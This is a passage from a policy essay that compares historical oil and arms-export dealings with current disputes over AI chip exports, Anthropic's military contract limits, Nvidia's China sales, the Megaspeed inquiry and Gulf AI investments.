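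When competitors offer a model that is just as good, a company's refusal changes little, and it is hard to see why the government needs to punish the company. If only one company has the best model, its refusal could prevent a dangerous use, but it also comes closest to the private veto that Thayer objects to. Companies could make their refusals more effective by all adopting the same limits, but the government would then have even more reason to complain that unelected executives were making its defence policy.

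### Sales to other governments

The argument from elections works best when a company deals with its own country's government, and is harder to apply to a sale abroad. If Washington encouraged Anthropic to supply an Emirati security service without restrictions, American voters could punish the president for it, but the people under surveillance could not. "All lawful uses" would also mean something different in a country where it is illegal to insult the ruler. The June directive would not apply because it covers only American agencies.

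Germany's government is as accountable to Germans as Trump's is to Americans, so as a buyer it could make the same demand of Anthropic. If the argument for complying rests on democratic authority, Anthropic would have to accept Germany's demand too. If it rests on loyalty to one's own country, Germans have a reason to prefer a German supplier.

Governments have a stronger claim when they forbid an export than when they demand one. States have long stopped companies from selling weapons and sensitive technology to foreigners, and the June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models follows that practice. A company that obeys a ban loses customers but does not have to take part in anything it considers wrong, as it would if it were forced to supply a foreign army.

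The two limits Anthropic defended would not have protected many foreigners from surveillance. Its policy for the department banned mass surveillance of Americans but allowed analyzing foreign intelligence. For example, a French minister who feared that American agencies were reading her messages would have been no better protected if Anthropic had won the argument.

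## What oil companies and arms makers show about serving a state

Long before Anthropic and the Department of War argued over Claude, governments depended on private companies for oil and weapons. They also used the companies' foreign business to support friendly rulers and shut out rivals. The American records are unusually good because in the 1970s a Senate subcommittee led by Frank Church obtained internal papers from oil and aircraft companies and questioned their executives.

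### Britain's share in Anglo-Persian, 1914

Before the First World War the Royal Navy was building warships that could burn only oil. In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, complained of a "long steady squeeze by the oil trusts", which had more than doubled the price within a few years, according to Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914). The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, was one of the few British producers outside the trusts.

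The navy at first planned only a 20-year supply contract. Churchill argued that such a contract would make the company far more valuable, so the state should own part of it and share the gain. The government agreed to pay £2 million for ordinary shares and £200,000 for preference shares and debentures, according to The Spectator (1914). This gave it 53% of the company, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*, though other accounts put the stake at 51%. The government could also appoint two directors with a veto over any board decision.

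Ministers did not want to run the business. The Treasury promised to use its veto only on matters of general policy, such as foreign and naval affairs, and the government declined to make the company buy British machinery because this would "hamper their commercial freedom". Parliament approved the purchase by 254 votes to 18. One doubter, an MP named Ponsonby, thought the deal brought the partition of Persia a step nearer, according to The Spectator. Britain never partitioned the country, but the deal meant that any Persian dispute with the company also involved the British government.

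### Aramco's tax credit, 1950

The United States tried to copy Britain and failed. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* (Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, 1975) describes how the American owners of the Saudi oil concession, later called Aramco, asked President Roosevelt in 1941 to lend the Saudi king $6 million. By the end of the war Saudi Arabia had received $99 million in American aid, some of it through Britain. In 1943 officials therefore proposed that the government buy Aramco outright. One of the government's negotiators said the owners "had gone fishing for a cod and had caught a whale". The owners refused to sell and later turned down an offer for only a third of the company, which left the government protecting a company it did not control.

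In 1950 Saudi Arabia introduced an income tax that, together with existing royalties, gave it half of Aramco's net profits. Time's *Foreign Trade Half Half* put the king's income at $90 million, compared with $60 million under the old royalty. Aramco accepted the tax because it could subtract what it paid from its American tax bill.

The Saudis called the payment a tax, which made a large difference to who paid for it. Suppose a company makes $100 million and pays American tax at 50%, leaving it with $50 million. A foreign king then asks for $30 million. If the company pays this as a royalty, it counts as a business expense, so taxable profit falls to $70 million, the American tax falls to $35 million, and the company keeps $35 million. If it pays the same sum as income tax, it can subtract the full $30 million from the $50 million it owes in the United States, so it still keeps $50 million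 and the US Treasury loses $30 million.

Other American oil companies in the Middle East soon made similar deals. In February 1953 Henry Byroade's *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State* estimated that the Treasury was losing about $200 million a year. Congress had created the credit decades earlier to prevent double taxation and had never voted to send this money to Middle Eastern governments. When Treasury officials wanted to consult congressional leaders, Byroade suggested that the executive branch settle the matter itself. He also doubted that a ruling against the companies would achieve much, because they could avoid it by incorporating abroad. A State Department colleague thought it unwise to keep the Treasury from consulting Congress, but hoped to resolve the issue "as quietly as possible".

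The arrangement served American policy because it gave Saudi Arabia more money and a reason to leave the concession with American companies. The Treasury's lawyers apparently considered it legal. But nobody had to decide openly whether the political benefit was worth $200 million a year, or whether the companies should have paid part of that sum.

### The Iranian consortium, 1954

Iran nationalised the British company's oil in 1951. The major oil companies would not buy it from Iran's new national company, and the British company threatened to sue anyone who did. Iranian production stopped. American officials feared that the country would fall under Soviet influence, and by late 1952 they wanted five American companies to help sell its oil: Exxon, Mobil, Socal, Texaco and Gulf, to use their later names.

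The Justice Department was investigating the same five companies for running a world oil cartel. At one meeting, according to a record in the Truman Library, officials discussed the awkwardness of "turning to men whom we have accused of a criminal action" for help with national security.

In January 1953 the Departments of State, Defense and Interior asked President Truman to end the criminal investigation of the oil companies. They called American oil operations "for all practical purposes, instruments of our foreign policy" in the Middle East. The Justice Department replied that the companies' cartel arrangements were private treaties made for profit, and that national security should rest on government decisions. Truman replaced the criminal case with a civil one. He told the chief prosecutor, Leonard Emmerglick, that he did so with great reluctance and only because General Omar Bradley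 had assured him that national security required it.

That August the Iranian army overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq, with secret help from the CIA. President Eisenhower sent Herbert Hoover Jr., an oil engineer, to get Iranian oil back on the market. Hoover took the job on condition that the Justice Department would not press the cartel suit, according to minutes quoted in *Divvying Up the Loot*. In January 1954 the companies told him that pressing the suit would harm their talks on a consortium. Within two weeks the attorney general advised that joining a consortium would not in itself break antitrust law.

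BP received 40% of the consortium, Shell 14% and a French company 6%. The five American companies took 8% each, then each gave up one percentage point to let in smaller American firms. Eleven of those firms had together asked for 36% but had to share 5%. When Church asked Howard Page, an Exxon executive, whether the smaller firms were "window dressing", Page agreed.

Page had a serious case for relying on the majors. Only they could sell so much oil outside the United States, and they could make room for it by holding back production elsewhere. Aramco's owners asked the Saudi king to accept slower growth in his country's output. But this meant that the government's plan for Iran depended on the majors' ability to hold back production across several countries, the same market power that its prosecutors were complaining about and trying to break up.

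The Defense Production Act of 1950 offered a more open way to do this. The president could approve a voluntary agreement among companies and protect it from antitrust prosecution, but the attorney general would then have to report to Congress on its effects on competition. Truman had considered using the Act, but Eisenhower's officials did not use it. Emmerglick inferred that they wanted to keep Congress out. The civil case continued in a weakened form for about ten years, and Emmerglick called the settlements that ended it "cosmetic".

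Wald's *A Cooperative Venture* describes the relationship between Aramco and the US government in the early 1950s as "mutual insurance", in which neither side exploited the other. That also fits the bargain over Iran fairly well, but others lost out. American taxpayers covered the Saudi tax credit, and smaller oil companies stayed mostly shut out of the Middle East.

### The embargo of 1973

In May 1973 King Faisal warned Aramco's owners, Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Socal, that he might nationalise the company if American policy towards Israel did not change. The four companies then lobbied Washington for months and reported back to the king, according to JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974). Socal's chairman wrote to shareholders and employees urging support for "the aspirations of the Arab people". A Senate investigator called Aramco an instrument of the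 Saudi government, but the subcommittee's chief counsel found no evidence that the lobbying had changed American policy.

War broke out in October, and the United States sent arms to Israel. On 20 October Saudi Arabia banned all oil shipments to the United States. The oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, told Aramco's president, Frank Jungers, that the company would have to enforce the embargo, including against the American military. The Saudis also demanded that details of the crude oil supplying American bases around the world be handed over within two days. Sampson recounts in *The Seven Sisters* that officials at Mobil and Texaco hesitated, but Exxon consulted the Defense Department and the Saudis got their figures. They then ordered Aramco to stop supplying the bases.

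The companies faced nationalisation if they did not cooperate, according to *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*, an official Defense Department history. In November the Pentagon said that it had lost nearly half its petroleum and would need 300,000 barrels a day from domestic supplies, Dawn reported. By February American imports of Arab oil had fallen from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000.

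Saudi Arabia secretly agreed to resume fuel deliveries to two American fleets, but the plan collapsed after Aramco's president, Jungers, mentioned it to Saudi ministry staff who were not supposed to know. The American ambassador, James Akins, learned of this from Yamani in January 1974. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State* (1974), he complained that Aramco had told the embassy nothing and might be concealing its president's role. Aramco, an American company, had known more than the ambassador about whether the navy would get its fuel.

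Elsewhere the oil companies softened the embargo. The Arab producers had also banned sales to the Netherlands, so Shell trebled its deliveries there from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran. The Dutch ended up no worse off than other countries. In *The Reckoning*, a later chapter of his book, Sampson quotes the Harvard professor Robert Stobaugh, who found that the companies had followed the embargo's terms in the Netherlands but frustrated its purpose. Stobaugh also pointed out that Saudi Arabia could enforce an embargo more easily through four companies than through a hundred.

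The stake in BP that Britain bought in 1914 gave the government surprisingly little help. Edward Heath, the prime minister, told the heads of Shell and BP not to cut supplies to Britain, and reminded BP's Eric Drake that the government owned half his company. Drake answered that he would obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should go short. Heath backed down because he was unwilling to take public responsibility for depriving an ally of oil.

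### How the United States sells weapons abroad

The US government controls arms exports much more tightly than it ever controlled oil. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer can apply for a State Department licence and sell directly to a foreign buyer. For many of the most important weapons, though, the US government makes the sale itself. A government-to-government sale usually works like this:

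1. The foreign government sends American officials a letter of request, perhaps for 20 fighter aircraft.
2. The State Department decides whether the sale suits American policy. The Pentagon works out the price, along with training, spare parts and security conditions.
3. For larger sales, the administration notifies Congress. Most buyers then wait at least 30 days; for NATO members and a few other close allies the period is 15.
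4. The two governments sign a letter of offer and acceptance.
5. The Pentagon buys the aircraft from the manufacturer, or takes them from its own stocks, and the foreign government pays the Pentagon.

The manufacturer may have spent years pursuing the buyer, but it cannot complete the sale on its own. It is clearly an instrument of foreign policy by the test set out earlier, and it is usually willing to be one.

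Congress can pass a resolution to block an arms sale, but the president can veto it, and no such resolution has ever stopped a sale. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees have had more influence through an informal review before the official notice, when they can ask the State Department to delay a sale. Presidents can bypass both checks by declaring an emergency, as the Trump administration did in 2019 to approve about $8 billion in arms for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without waiting for the review period.

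A foreign government that buys American weapons must promise not to pass them on without American consent, and to use them only for permitted purposes such as legitimate self-defence. The Pentagon checks on government-to-government sales through a programme called Golden Sentry, and the State Department checks on commercial ones through Blue Lantern. For sensitive items such as shoulder-fired missiles, inspectors check serial numbers and look at how the buyer stores them. These inspections work well for finding out whether a missile is still in its bunker, but poorly for finding out whether a pilot bombed a legitimate target.

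### Lockheed's bribes

Church's subcommittee also investigated Lockheed, an aircraft maker that had survived a financial crisis in 1971 because Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans. In early 1976 the subcommittee revealed that Lockheed had paid millions of dollars to foreign officials and agents to win orders. In 1983 a Japanese court convicted a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, of taking 500 million yen to help sell Lockheed airliners. In the Netherlands, Prince Bernhard, the queen's husband, gave up his military posts after an inquiry into his dealings with the company.

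Lockheed's main agent in Japan, Yoshio Kodama, was a leading figure on the far right. Senator Frank Church complained that the company had in effect run its own foreign policy there by subsidising a political movement that Washington opposed. A government that helps a company sell abroad may therefore not know what political activity it is supporting.

Other American companies were doing the same. More than 400 admitted to questionable payments after the Securities and Exchange Commission offered them lenient treatment for coming forward. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which prohibits bribing foreign officials to win business and requires companies listed in the United States to keep accurate accounts. The Act still allows secrecy on the state's behalf, because it exempts a company from the accounting rules if it is cooperating with a federal agency on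 national security and has a written directive from the agency's head. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the Act, partly because he said it harmed American foreign policy. Prosecutors resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

### The F-35s that the Emirates did not get

The United Arab Emirates had long wanted the F-35, America's most advanced export fighter, and its chances improved when it recognised Israel in 2020. That November the Trump administration told Congress it planned to sell the Emirates up to 50 of the aircraft for $10.4 billion, as part of a $23 billion arms package. The Senate narrowly declined to block the sale, and the two governments signed an agreement on Trump's last day in office in January 2021.

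The Biden administration reviewed the agreement and decided to go ahead, but wanted assurances about the F-35's security. American officials worried about the Emirates' growing ties with China, including the use of Huawei equipment in its mobile networks. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, cost and restrictions on how it could operate the aircraft. It had just ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France, though an Emirati commander said these would complement the F-35, not replace it.

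Lockheed Martin, the F-35's maker, could do little about any of this. It lost a large order over telephone networks and a port that it had no part in. The Emirates also showed that a rich buyer can give up a prestigious American product, even after signing, if the conditions are too intrusive. Washington still benefited from the conditions, because they kept the aircraft's secrets away from networks it did not trust.

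### What carries over to AI

Aramco obeyed Saudi Arabia because it could not move the oil field. A company that runs its model over the internet can leave a country much more easily, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it shut off two models after a US order. A company threatened by a foreign government would risk losing its customers there and perhaps an office, but not the model itself.

Chips in a host country are more like an oil field, because the host can seize them, though the company that loses them may be a cloud provider rather than the model's developer. They give the host less leverage than an oil field does. AI chips fall behind within a few years, while a field can produce for decades, and a host that seized chips would probably get no more of them from the United States. But it could use the chips at once, whereas Iran had much more trouble with its nationalised oil because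 it needed foreign buyers.

A host government can make demands without seizing anything. Before Saudi Arabia cut off the American military, it asked Aramco for information. A host could similarly ask a data centre's operator who its customers are and how much computing power each uses, and threaten to withdraw its permits or electricity. Washington should decide in advance what the operator may hand over, and require it to report such demands to the embassy. The companies' lobbying in 1973 is also a warning that executives who fear for a foreign investment may argue for the host's policies at home while sincerely believing they are serving their own country.

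Private gain is harder to compare, because export support for AI takes several forms. Officials can estimate the cost of a subsidised loan, and Congress can limit it. An export licence costs the Treasury almost nothing but may be worth billions to a chip maker. The Aramco tax credit is a reason to ask who would pay for a benefit if the company did not, and whether anyone has voted for it. It is weaker evidence that companies always capture their government's policy, since the Saudi king gained more than Aramco did.

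The antitrust case may be the most useful precedent for AI. The government was lenient with the oil companies because it needed them and had no good substitutes. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so officials who need them abroad may likewise hesitate to enforce competition, privacy or safety laws against them at home. But this isn't certain. In early 2026, the Department of War praised Claude and punished Anthropic anyway, perhaps because it could turn to OpenAI and others, whereas the oil majors had negotiated together. The Defense Production Act still allows voluntary agreements with antitrust protection. If AI companies need to cooperate for national security, that procedure would be better than a private understanding with prosecutors because it leaves a public record.

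Arms makers have usually let the customer decide how safe a weapon must be, and American law partly protects them when they do. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot sued over his helicopter's escape hatch, which they said had trapped him under water because it opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

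The duty to warn would suit AI well. A developer that objected to a use and was overruled could still be required to tell the agency in writing how often its model fails at that task. The rest of the rule fits less well, because nobody can write precise specifications for everything a general-purpose model might do. The same model may also have both military and civilian users. A company can make a separate version for the military, as Anthropic did, but the habits and training methods it develops for one customer may affect what it sells to others.

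A large private business makes it easier for an AI company than for an arms maker to refuse a government contract, but it also gives the government more to threaten in retaliation. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its revenue from the US government and most of the rest from foreign governments, so it can hardly afford to refuse them. Anthropic could afford to lose its military contract, but the government's measures also frightened its other customers.

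Owning shares in an AI company would not necessarily solve the government's problem either. Heath's government owned half of BP but could not get it to favour Britain without an order that Heath was unwilling to sign. A government that wants an AI company to put its own country first in an emergency should require this in a law or contract beforehand and specify who will go without.

Officials could borrow more from the rules for arms exports than from those for oil. They could count chips by serial number much as they count missiles, and a company that hosts its own model can record how customers use it, which no missile maker can do. Those records might expose a foreign ministry's secrets, so buyers will resist sharing them, much as the Emirates resisted limits on its aircraft. A waiting period for Congress to review sales would be easier to adopt. The Commerce Department's timetable for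 chip licences has none, so a chip sale worth billions of dollars can get less scrutiny from Congress than a much smaller missile sale.

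## Whether governments direct the companies or companies direct policy

In the 1950s American officials were lenient with the oil companies because the government needed them, and critics now suspect that Washington treats Nvidia similarly. Nvidia designs chips and is not a frontier AI company, but the frontier companies depend on it. Its sales to China are the best-documented case in which a government and an AI supplier have both tried to shape the same decision.

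### Two reversals on chips for China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers and gave it less computing power than its best products to keep it below earlier American export limits. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which immediately stopped the sales. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use.

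The trade deal over rare earths in June 2025 made licensed sales possible, and in July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the H20 in China. He told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a rule requiring the payment.

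In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China. This time the government's share would be 25%. He excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The tariff and licence rule of January 2026 then gave the arrangement a legal form. Sales are still not guaranteed, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200.

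Huang and the chief executives of Apple, Tesla and the memory-chip maker Micron travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. Bloomfield and Gordon point out that Washington wanted these executives to help it compete with China while the executives were lobbying to sell there.

### Applying the three questions

Under the three-question test above, Nvidia is more clearly an instrument of foreign policy when the government blocks a sale than when it allows one.

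| Decision | Did the government choose or veto the buyer? | Did the terms reflect the state's aims? | Would Nvidia have acted differently alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 stopped, April 2025 | Yes, it blocked sales to China without a licence | Yes, it wanted to deny China computing power | Yes, it would have kept selling |
| H20 allowed again, summer 2025 | Yes, through licences | Partly: Washington wanted rare earths and a share of the revenue | Only by keeping the 15% |
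| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Yes, only approved customers could buy | Partly: a 25% share, with a security review in the United States | It would have kept the 25%, and probably sold newer chips too |

When a government permits a sale that the company already wanted, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government traded the permission for something or the company won it by lobbying. Bloomfield and Gordon attribute Trump's change of course to months of pressure from Huang. The timing fits, but Washington also needed China's rare earths and could offer the H20 in return.

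The H200 decision is harder to explain this way, because the two governments had agreed to a trade truce more than a month earlier. Nvidia's influence is therefore a more likely explanation, though some officials, such as David Sacks, needed little persuading.

Revenue is probably not the main reason either. If Nvidia sold $10 billion worth of H200s, a 25% share would bring in $2.5 billion, which is tiny beside a federal budget of about $7 trillion. But the share changes officials' incentives, because anyone who proposes to stop the sales has to justify the lost income. The share also does nothing about the original security concern, since the chips are just as useful to the Chinese military whether or not Nvidia pays the US Treasury.

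### What the government can offer and threaten

Bloomfield and Gordon think companies have gained influence partly because they no longer need the government's money. The federal share of American research spending fell from 65% in 1960 to 19% in 2024. NASA and the Defense Department were also once essential customers, and were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production.

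Federal purchases now make up less than 1% of sales at Micron, Alphabet, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Meta. Nvidia reports no revenue from direct federal contracts, though it may have some that is classified. By contrast, Chinese orders accounted for more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. In 2025, companies headquartered in China accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales.

A hypothetical chip company with $100 billion in sales might get less than $1 billion of that from the US government and more than $20 billion from Chinese customers. Its executives would have good reason to risk annoying the government in order to keep selling to China.

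However, these figures cover only the government's role as a customer and a funder of research. It can also refuse licences, impose tariffs and open investigations, so it has lost much less of its ability to hurt technology companies than of its ability to reward them. Anthropic estimated that it stood to lose far more from the government's measures against it than from the end of its military contract.

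Threats can stop a sale, but they give a company no reason to support the policy, so it keeps lobbying to change it. This is a good argument for the research tax credits that Bloomfield and Gordon propose, though the amount needed is uncertain. Their 2022 figure predates most of the controls and much of the growth in American demand for AI chips, so Nvidia probably depends less on China now.

### What the autumn summits said about AI

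Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

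At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into its definition. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also told the wider summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

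Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific commitment. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The commitment, though vaguer in Bessent's wording, resembles one of the two limits that Anthropic had refused to drop from its contract with the Department of War. The administration had punished Anthropic for demanding that limit, but apparently accepted something close to it from a rival government.

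Trump and Xi did not settle their dispute over AI chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Days before the meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security had tightened the controls with its remote-access rule. If Nvidia were dictating chip policy, a friendly summit would have been a good time for Trump to relax the controls. But Huang had resigned a week earlier, so the company may have had less influence than usual.

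### Megaspeed and the paused inquiry

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. It became an official Nvidia partner in 2023 and bought more than $4.8 billion of chips over about two years, according to *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026). American investigators suspect that it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and prosecutors had announced no charges by mid-November 2026, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

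A joint statement with the Commerce Department, published by the Department of Justice (2026), gives the official sequence:

- 2024: the Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed.
- May 2025: investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed's site and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.
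- Afterwards: the Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of a further episode. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, allegedly emailed the Commerce agents to say that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official in their department, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book. Some officials worried that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

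The joint statement does not mention the emails, but both accounts could be true. The Justice Department might have taken over because the case had become criminal, because the contact had caused a problem, or both. Most of the allegations come from unnamed officials. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

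Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, makes a stronger accusation in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). She wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that suspending the inquiry had let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips. But if Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, two months before the alleged emails, any later chips probably came from other sellers. Nvidia would also have had no new sales to Megaspeed to protect, though it could still have wanted to limit an inquiry into its earlier sales.

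Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government's investigations. Its board has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer.

Parts of the government seem to have disagreed about Megaspeed. Cantwell wrote that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments had warned Commerce about the company for months and wanted to restrict it. By mid-November Commerce had still not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply. When the issue came up that month, Bessent said "Commerce has the pen".

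If Cantwell is right, three departments together could not get an unwilling fourth to issue a restriction. A company that wants to avoid a restriction may need to persuade only one department, which is much easier than controlling a whole government's policy. The rest of the government still faces some of the diplomatic consequences. According to Public Trust Tracker, Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help with its own inquiry in September 2025 and later complained that it had received "limited information or assistance".

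### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after news reports of two affairs. One was with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied that she did, and some American intelligence sources have since questioned the suspicion.

The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had warned Trump about the relationship on the way to a summit in Beijing in May. Trump has denied hearing about it then. If the report is accurate, he brought along an executive whom his own officials considered a security risk.

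On 22 November Trump publicly called for Nvidia to take Huang back, and the board voted unanimously to do so the next day. Nvidia said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump also said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had followed export controls.

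Presidents rarely campaign for a private company's choice of chief executive. But Nvidia's board may have wanted Huang back anyway, since it had supported him when the first reports appeared and the company's shares fell by as much as 13% after he left. The government's reassurance probably made the decision easier.

Trump's support for Huang could also affect enforcement. The FBI, Congress and Nvidia's board were all investigating matters related to the company in November, and federal investigators now know that the president has vouched for its chief executive. Truman had to order prosecutors to drop their criminal case against the oil companies, but officials who know what the president wants might treat a company leniently without an order.

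Congress depends less on the president's approval. Before Huang resigned, the Republican chairs of three House committees had asked him for a closed briefing, and Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials affected the Megaspeed inquiry. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 1 December Huang was facing questions in Congress about export controls and his resignation.

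In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the most forceful case for corporate capture. He argues that Nvidia spent years trying to take control of chip policy, and that this matters more than whether Alice Huang was a spy. The two reversals on chip sales give his argument some support. But he also treats Megaspeed's smuggling and Nvidia's role in covering it up as established facts, even though no court has found that either happened.

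### Four ways that states and companies affect each other

Governments may direct AI companies while those companies also direct policy. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues against treating the relationship as a contest that one side must lose. It defines power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. Each side can increase or reduce the other's power, which gives four possible combinations.

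| Relationship | Singh and Reuel's example | Cases involving Nvidia and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A state strengthens a company | Trump's deregulation and support for the Stargate data centres | Permission to sell the H20 and H200; Trump's support for Huang |
| A state constrains a company | The European Union's digital and AI laws | The halt to H20 sales; Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk |
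| A company strengthens a state | DeepSeek's censorship and its use in Chinese surveillance | Nvidia's payments on sales to China; its refusal to sell to Megaspeed |
| A company constrains a state | The use of Meta's platforms for foreign interference in elections | Nvidia's lobbying; Anthropic's refusal of two military uses; if the allegation is true, Nvidia's contact with the Megaspeed investigators |

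Several of these cases belong in more than one row. The H200 decision gave Nvidia a market and the Treasury revenue, and it may also have weakened the government's ability to hold back Chinese AI. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they cannot measure changes in power, that a company's intentions are often unclear, and that they consider only immediate effects. Later effects matter here because a government that starts to rely on chip revenue may find it harder to end the sales.

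The scheme also covers only the state and the company, so it leaves out the effect on other countries. Nvidia and the Treasury could both benefit from a chip sale that helps a Chinese developer catch up with Anthropic. That sale would be a failure for a foreign policy meant to preserve America's lead over China.

### Stopping a product and keeping it stopped

The best evidence that companies do not control policy is how quickly the government can act against them. It stopped H20 sales by informing Nvidia of a new licence requirement, and in June 2026 a government order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide within hours. Neither company could prevent this, regardless of its revenue or its dependence on federal contracts.

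Neither ban lasted long, though. Anthropic's models were back after 18 days, and officials promised after about three months to license the H20 again. Bloomfield and Gordon blame such reversals on corporate lobbying, which is plausible, but the government may instead have got what it wanted or realised that the ban was a mistake.

The government has held firm for much longer on Nvidia's most powerful chips. It first restricted their sale to China in October 2022, and the controls remained in place after the change of president. When Trump allowed sales of the H200, he kept the ban on Blackwell and Rubin despite years of lobbying by Nvidia.

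Companies therefore seem to have the most influence over details, such as which older chips they may sell, how long a new restriction lasts and how quickly officials act against a suspicious customer. These details can be worth billions of dollars to Nvidia and can determine how much computing power China gets. But the government decides whether a sale is legal and can change its mind without the company's consent.

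## What the Gulf agreements gave each side

The US government's power to allow or forbid chip sales matters a great deal in the Gulf, where governments have money, land and energy but no factories for advanced chips. Since 2024, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all obtained American chips on terms that the US government negotiated or approved. The Gulf states received permission to buy, the US government received mostly promises, and American companies received customers and sites.

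### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is the leading AI company in the Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls it, so a deal with G42 is close to a deal with the state. American officials had doubts about the company. The New York Times described its chief executive, Peng Xiao, and other executives as "associated with" DarkMatter, an Emirati hacking and cyber-intelligence firm, in a passage quoted in CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42*. Officials also worried that China could get American technology through G42. In late 2023 the company announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its Chinese investments, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

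In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the companies, though both governments helped to shape it and Microsoft consulted members of Congress from both parties. It commits the companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Microsoft's announcements list these subjects but not the terms. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board, so it can monitor the company from the inside, which no export inspector can do. But it is also G42's shareholder and supplier, and would lose money if it reported a serious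 breach.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that its spending in the Emirates would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including just over $10 billion for data centres. The Biden administration had licensed it to ship chips with the computing power of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. This was probably around 8,000 chips, since a GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100. Microsoft uses its Emirati chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, so a cloud provider's export licences also determine where frontier AI companies can serve customers from.

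### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

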